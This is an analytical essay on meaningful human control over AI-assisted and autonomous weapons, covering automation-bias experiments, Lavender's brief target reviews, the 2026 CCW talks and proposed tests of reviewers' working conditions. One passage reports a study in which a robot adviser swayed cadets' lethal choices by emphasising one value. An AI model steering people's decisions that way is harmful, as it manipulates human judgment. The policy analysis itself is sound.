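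Experiments on following orders measure the sense of agency, the feeling that one controls one's actions and their consequences. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* describes the usual method. When people press a key by choice and a tone follows, the gap between the two tends to feel shorter than it was. A weaker illusion indicates a weaker sense of agency.

In *Only giving orders?*, people pressed keys that could give someone else an electric shock, sometimes by choice and sometimes on command. The illusion was weaker when they followed orders, whether or not the key produced a shock. In the first of two experiments, the people who gave the orders also showed a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted themselves. It seems that when one person decides and another acts, neither may feel that they fully caused the result. This is close to what critics of bureaucratised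 killing fear, although misjudging a short interval is very different from a soldier's sense of guilt.

Military life may further weaken the sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians. Civilians showed the usual drop in agency under orders. The cadets did not, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. The researchers attribute this to the military environment, since the effect among civilians did not depend on how well suited they thought they were to military life. Confirming this would require testing the same people before and after they joined.

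A person may decline a recommendation, unlike an order. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested recommendations on 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. Sacrificing every soldier would mean about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing every civilian about four million. Most cadets began with a compromise between the two.

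When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answer. The share was nearly the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer.

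Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so the cadets may have changed their answers partly because they sensed that the researchers expected a new one each time. Even so, the experiment suggests that a machine can influence a decision about killing without getting any fact wrong, perhaps just by emphasising one value and leaving out another.

### From students to officers at war

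Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that people tend to accept a machine's mistakes, and this tendency has appeared in many kinds of people, including experienced radiologists. Targeting officers probably share it, but the size of the effect varies too much between studies to predict how large it would be in a war. Radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, while sonar specialists accepted about a quarter of the false circles. The studies differed in their tasks, difficulty and methods of counting.

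Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. A targeting officer has more knowledge than their students and may have hours of video or an analyst to consult. He may also be exhausted, grieving or under pressure from superiors to approve more targets. These conditions could raise or lower his error rate, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

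The cadets are more like the people who will do this work, but they had not yet served as officers. Fewer than half of those invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The test measured whether they accepted bad advice in a game lasting about 12 minutes, so it can't show whether they would still check carefully at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Smith's sonar experiment is more realistic because its participants had trained for the job and worked with real sonar data, though they were examining objects on the sea floor, not people.

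Some failures may also have causes outside individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army instructs its personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than operator bias. They doubt early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds for each target, but if those reports are right, even a reviewer with no automation bias could have done little in that time. Team experiments in which a commander sets quotas and deadlines while reviewers check the files could separate the effects of organisational pressure from those of operator bias.

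## What the evidence requires of meaningful human control

Trained people often accept a machine's mistakes, so putting a person between the software and the weapon does not guarantee that the person controls the weapon. Critics of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, raised this problem before researchers had run most of the experiments on it. These critics eventually called for meaningful human control.

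### From a ban to a standard of control

In 2012, a year before his article on drone labour, Asaro argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* for a ban on autonomous weapons. He proposed a duty not to let a machine start lethal force unless a human has decided, for each attack, that it is morally and legally legitimate. He based this partly on human rights law, which forbids states to take life arbitrarily. In his view, the deliberation that makes a killing lawful involves interpreting rules and weighing circumstances, which only people can do, so a more accurate machine would not remove his objection.

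Asaro also saw that a human in the loop might not be enough. He wrote that the person who decides needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. In an April 2013 paper, the group asked what that meant in practice and called for meaningful control over individual attacks. In a second paper that year, it listed the requirements for such control. Operators must know about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why a person or system proposed the target. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must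 be accountable for the outcome.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who developed the idea for Article 36 in 2016, gave the example of a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, and does not have meaningful control. The word "meaningful" ruled out token control but did not specify how much control was enough, so governments could support the phrase while disagreeing about what it required.

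### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea of meaningful human control more precise. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when they would act differently if they had good reason to. They extended this theory to systems of people and machines and proposed two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

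A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that searches for enemy radar and dives into any it finds. An ambulance then stops beside a radar to pick up a wounded soldier. The commander would now want the drone to wait, but a drone that reacts only to the radar signal attacks anyway. It fails the tracking condition even though every part worked as designed.

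Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result. In the same example, the engineers may know that the drone cannot recognise an ambulance but regard the attack as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but believes that the drone can recognise one. Nobody then meets both requirements.

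Human reviewers can also cause a system to fail the tracking condition. An officer who checks only whether a target is a man makes the system responsive to the target's sex, but no more responsive to whether the target is a fighter.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A drone could meet both if it reliably waited for the ambulance to leave and its commander knew its limits. Asaro would still object, because nobody had judged that particular killing. A sufficiently reliable machine might be enough if the purpose of control is to keep force in line with human reasons, but not if everyone has a right to have another person decide before they are killed.

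Tracking is also hard to verify because it depends on how a system would act if the facts were different, and testers cannot stage every situation that will arise in a war.

### The American standard of human judgment

The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise this judgment. The Biden administration revised the directive in January 2023. American diplomats explained in a 2018 working paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgment about using force does not require manual control of the weapon.

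A ship's defensive gun illustrates the difference. It fires automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor could not react in time. Nobody approves each burst, but the captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch the gun on and checking that no airliner is near. The American standard fits this case well, whereas requiring a person to approve every target would make the gun too slow to stop the missiles.

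The directive requires that weapons pass realistic tests, that operators receive training and be able to understand the controls, and that senior officials approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But it sets no minimum time for review and gives reviewers no right to see the original evidence. Commanders who want more speed also help decide what counts as "appropriate".

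The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). A memorandum he signed that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In late September the 2023 text was still the latest public version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

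### The experts' report of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for a total of 30 days to draft elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

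The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. He added that personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets, but if they approve only a category, such as all tanks in a valley, and the machine decides which ones to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

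Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the wording. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with the weapon. The final text refers more loosely to components "operating together", so it could include networked sensors and analytical software, even if their role changes from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that states might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

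A program like Lavender would probably still fall outside the characterisation, because officers approve the names it generates and pilots drop the bombs. The wording sets no minimum for how long a human intervention must last or how well informed it must be, so a 20-second approval counts as an intervention under a literal reading.

The report also includes a requirement for control and human judgment, but the drafters changed its wording several times. A December 2025 draft, the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2026), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that in January the chair moved this requirement from the part on existing law to the duties specific to these weapons. In a statement dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the experts to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control".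 By that evening delegates were using the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". A state could therefore argue that control by software is enough if a person exercised judgment earlier.

The experts also lost several safeguards on the last day, when American and Russian diplomats had them removed, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that Tan summarises. These provisions required that systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. At one closed meeting, the UN cameras were off and civil society observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), based on the same investigation, also reports the removal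 of the human review requirement. Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive.

The United States had explained its general objection in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, its diplomats said that "human control" was a new term, that the laws of war did not require it, and that states understood it differently. They wanted the group to set out existing legal duties and specific measures that would help armed forces fulfil them. States do disagree about the term, and so do the philosophers. But human review of targets proposed by AI is a specific measure, so this argument is no reason to delete it. Such a review would be impossible for the ship's gun, but the drafters could have made an exception for defence against missiles.

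Other governments limited what the remaining text might commit them to. According to transcripts of the talks, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control of a weapon, while Russia said that human control was important but that each state should choose its own methods. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the record of a preparatory meeting held the following week, quotes in den Bosch as calling the report a "monumental result". Austria called it well below expectations and complained of late deletions, but wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

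### The outcome of the Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide on negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states on 18 November to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

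In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how the conference ended. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters gave up one element after another during the night of 20 November. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, they proposed negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly rejected those words and the word "negotiate".

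The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Supporters of a treaty can still pursue one outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends, but the countries that block rules in Geneva could decline to join.

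### Six tests of working conditions

No treaty defines how much time, knowledge or authority a reviewer needs, but research on drone crews, targeting officers and experimental subjects makes it possible to be more specific.

A reviewer prevents a wrongful strike only if evidence of the mistake reaches him, he notices it, and his refusal stops the attack. Let *e* be the share of wrongful strikes for which the evidence reaches him, *n* the share of those in which he notices the problem and refuses, and *r* the share of those refusals that actually prevent the strike. The share of wrongful strikes that he prevents is then

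*e* × *n* × *r*.

Suppose *e* is 80 per cent and *n* and *r* are 50 per cent each. The reviewer then prevents 20 per cent of wrongful strikes. Better training might raise *n* to 75 per cent, which would increase the share prevented to 30 per cent. Making every refusal effective would instead increase it to 40 per cent. If commanders can always find somebody else to approve the strike, *r* is zero and the reviewer prevents no wrongful strikes, however well trained.

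Access to the underlying evidence determines *e*. The reviewer should be able to open the original recordings and images and see how old they are, because a summary may repeat the error he needs to find. Logs can show whether he opened them. Access will not help if all the sources are out of date, so someone must also have the authority to order a new photograph before the strike.

Time affects *n*, but a fixed number of minutes would suit some decisions badly. Armed forces could instead set a minimum for each kind of file by planting known errors in ordinary files and giving reviewers different time limits. If reviewers caught 20 per cent of the errors in one minute, 50 per cent in ten and 52 per cent in thirty, ten minutes would be a sensible minimum. Logs should also record how much of the available time reviewers use, since some may hurry even when nobody requires it.

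Workload and rest, measured by decisions per shift, hours worked and sleep, also affect *n*. American drone crews often misreported their rest to avoid leaving colleagues with extra work, so an armed force should check rosters and sleep independently. It should also run the planted-error tests at the end of a night shift, when people may be tired but still confident.

A competent reviewer should know how to operate the targeting software and which mistakes it tends to make, such as identifying the wrong man when a target has given his phone to his brother. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks, describes a user's functional understanding of a system as a key part of meaningful human control. A training certificate is weak evidence of this understanding. A better test is whether the reviewer catches planted errors of this kind without also rejecting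 many sound targets.

The power to refuse determines *r*. An armed force can record how often reviewers refuse, how often another person then approves the same strike, and what happens to the careers of those who refused. A low refusal count proves little if the software makes few errors, but it can be revealing when the error rate is known. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 names a day, 10 per cent of them are wrong and he catches half of the wrong ones. The chance of a day without a refusal is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, and the chance of three such days in a row is about one in 10,000. An inspector who found a week without refusals could conclude, without reading any secret files, that the review was catching far fewer errors than that.

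Feedback on errors makes it possible to improve the other conditions. After a strike, somebody has to establish who died and tell the people who selected and approved the target. Without this feedback, reviewers cannot learn which warning signs matter, and their superiors cannot tell careful reviewers from careless ones. Telling operators about every death may distress them, so an armed force should provide support with the feedback, not simply send them images of the dead.

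### One drone crew and one reviewer

The tests give different results for a Reaper crew in Nevada in about 2019 and for B., the Israeli officer who reviewed Lavender's targets in late 2023. The crew in this comparison has followed a man on an approved list for three weeks. The information about its working conditions comes from the American audits, surveys and interviews, while the information about B.'s comes from him and his fellow officers.

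| Test | Reaper crew | Lavender reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Three weeks of watching | About 20 seconds |
| Underlying evidence | Live video, but possibly not the file that put the man on the list | The target's voice, with no duty to open the intelligence |
| Workload and rest | Twelve-hour shifts that move every five to eight weeks | Dozens of names a day; hours and sleep unknown |
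| Competence | Qualified, but from a school short of instructors | An intelligence officer; training on the software's errors unknown |
| Power to refuse | Can hold fire, with uncertain consequences | Can reject a name, but superiors demand more targets |
| Feedback on errors | Sees the dead, but may never learn who they were | Often does not learn whether the target died |

The crew clearly has enough time, but it is not rested enough, and its access to the evidence it needs depends on the type of error. If a child walks up to the house, the crew can see the child and call off the strike. If an analyst has confused two men with the same name, the video may show nothing wrong, however long the crew watches. The crew has considerable control over how and when the man dies, but much less over the decision to target him. Commanders could give the crew more control over that decision by showing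 it a summary of the evidence, including any doubts analysts had raised.

B. lacked the time, evidence and feedback that meaningful control requires, and pressure from his superiors makes it unlikely that he could have refused. More time alone would not have given him control, because he could have listened to the same voice for half an hour without learning whether the man was a fighter. He would also have needed to see the original intelligence and hear about earlier mistakes.

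The tests examine only the last people in the chain in both cases. B.'s superiors decided how high a score Lavender required and how many bystanders a strike could kill, and these decisions affected far more people than any single approval did. Armed forces should therefore ask the same questions about them: what the commander who lowered the threshold knew about the additional errors, how long he considered the change, and whether his legal adviser could have stopped him. Tracing requires somebody who understands such a change and accepts responsibility for its effects, and the reviewer will rarely be that person.

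### The moral crumple zone

When a strike goes wrong, the last person to act is the easiest to blame. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over what happened, and so protect the technology's reputation.

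One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, made mistakes and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on these mistakes. Elish points out that automation had taken away the pilots' routine practice and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

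A reviewer of algorithmic targets is in an even weaker position than a pilot, who at least has instruments and a way to fly the aircraft. An officer's name on an approval proves that a human made the decision and gives investigators somebody to hold responsible. The engineers who chose the training data and the commander who demanded more targets are harder to connect with a particular death. So far, blame falling mainly on the reviewing officer is a risk in algorithmic targeting more than a documented pattern.

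The concept can also excuse too much. An operator may receive more than his share of the blame and still have done wrong, as the Predator pilot in the Uruzgan case did when he suggested without good evidence that the passengers were using human shields. The six tests help separate an operator's fault from his superiors'. A well-rested reviewer with the full file and a real right to refuse bears much of the blame if he approves a strike on a school, but most of it belongs to his commander if the commander gave him 20 seconds and no file. Investigators should therefore record working conditions before they judge the operator's decision.

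### Systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic, who had earlier compared some drone strikes to executions, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz raise an objection to autonomous weapons that better accuracy would not answer. They argue that many of history's worst killings were calm and methodical. Officials sorted people into categories and killed them by procedure, and the absence of passion did not restrain them. Renic and Schwarz are replying to supporters of such weapons, who often point out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, which machines do not feel.

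Renic and Schwarz argue that systematic killing does moral damage in two ways. It reduces the victims to members of a category, and it weakens the killers' capacity to see the victims as people and to question their own actions. An autonomous weapon has to represent a person as a pattern in data before it can attack, and it allows its users to kill many people without confronting any of them. Renic and Schwarz conclude that these weapons tend to make killing systematic, even when nobody intends an atrocity.

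The same reasoning can apply with a human in the loop, as Renic and Schwarz argued in a later essay on Israel's targeting software, which refers in its title to the "inhuman-in-the-loop". A score represents a person as a pattern whether or not an officer later approves it. B. said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the work easier for him, which is close to what Renic and Schwarz fear.

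Their argument applies much less to a crew that watches one man for weeks. The crew may become numb or come to hate him, but they at least see the person they are going to kill. Whether killing is systematic therefore depends less on human presence than on how many targets each person handles, how much that person knows about them and whether superiors reward numbers.

Critics could object that Renic and Schwarz's argument applies too broadly. Artillery crews also fire at coordinates, and some systematic procedures are good, such as those that distinguish soldiers from civilians or a checklist that stops an attack on a hospital. Their argument is most convincing when the organisation uses its procedures to produce more targets and treats doubts as delays. Their claim about the killers' moral capacity also needs better evidence than testimony.

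### Whether people should stay in the decision

Some people might welcome autonomous weapons for the operators' sake. In a 2022 article, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar consider the possibility that soldiers may escape the burden of killing, and the moral injury that can follow, if a machine decides whom to kill. This would benefit a sensor operator who joined at 17 and has nightmares about a strike, and the state that recruited him has a duty to protect him.

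Much of the known harm to operators has causes other than making the decision to kill. Drone crews complained most about too few staff, rotating shifts and long hours, which an air force can change while keeping humans in charge of decisions. Many Ukrainian veterans found it harder to watch comrades die without being able to help than to kill the enemy. A supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon but cannot intervene might have a similar experience. Someone would still have to examine the results of the strikes, and the American investigator who developed PTSD from recordings had not fired at anyone. Autonomy would remove one source of guilt, but it would also remove a person who might notice a mistake that endangers the people under the drone. Concern for operators is a good reason to hire more people and to automate take-offs and routine flying, but a poor reason to automate the decision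 to kill.

Others, including Enemark, accept some psychological harm to operators in order to keep a person who may hold fire when something seems wrong. The operator may suffer, but a wrongful strike kills somebody who had no say.

The most serious objection is that human control might also harm bystanders. If a machine acting alone killed fewer civilians than a machine with a human reviewer, keeping the reviewer would lead to more civilian deaths as well as psychological harm to the reviewer. Asaro's principle would require a state to accept those extra deaths, which is hard to defend to the victims' families. No armed force has published evidence that machines acting alone kill fewer civilians. A fair comparison would have to include well-rested reviewers with enough time and information, and count strikes that hit the right person but killed too many people nearby. Until such evidence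 exists, possible gains in accuracy are not a sufficient reason to remove people from the decision. But the psychological harm to operators is justified only if they have real control, and an officer in B.'s position bears the guilt but can prevent very little.

Fitzgerald and *Humanwashing* are more critical of human approval itself. An armed force can describe a system as under human control because an officer signs off each target, even if he approves almost everything. Such nominal control can be worse than openly autonomous killing because it reassures the public, may keep the system outside rules on autonomous weapons, and provides someone to blame.

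Even a weak human role provides witnesses. The public knows about Lavender and the 20-second checks of its targets largely because officers who had approved those targets were troubled enough to speak. Had software carried out the whole process, there would have been fewer witnesses and probably no such account. It is also easier to strengthen an existing review than to restore an abolished one. But the witnesses came forward only after the strikes, too late to help the people killed.

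This makes a weak review worth improving, but a government should not call it control on that basis. A government that relies on human approval should have to show that its reviewers prevent mistakes, using evidence of how often they catch deliberately planted errors, how often they refuse approval, and what checks after strikes find. It could let independent inspectors with security clearances examine the records and publish only the totals. If it cannot show that its reviewers prevent mistakes, other states should treat the system as if it selected its targets without human intervention, and apply to it whatever rules they adopt for autonomous weapons.
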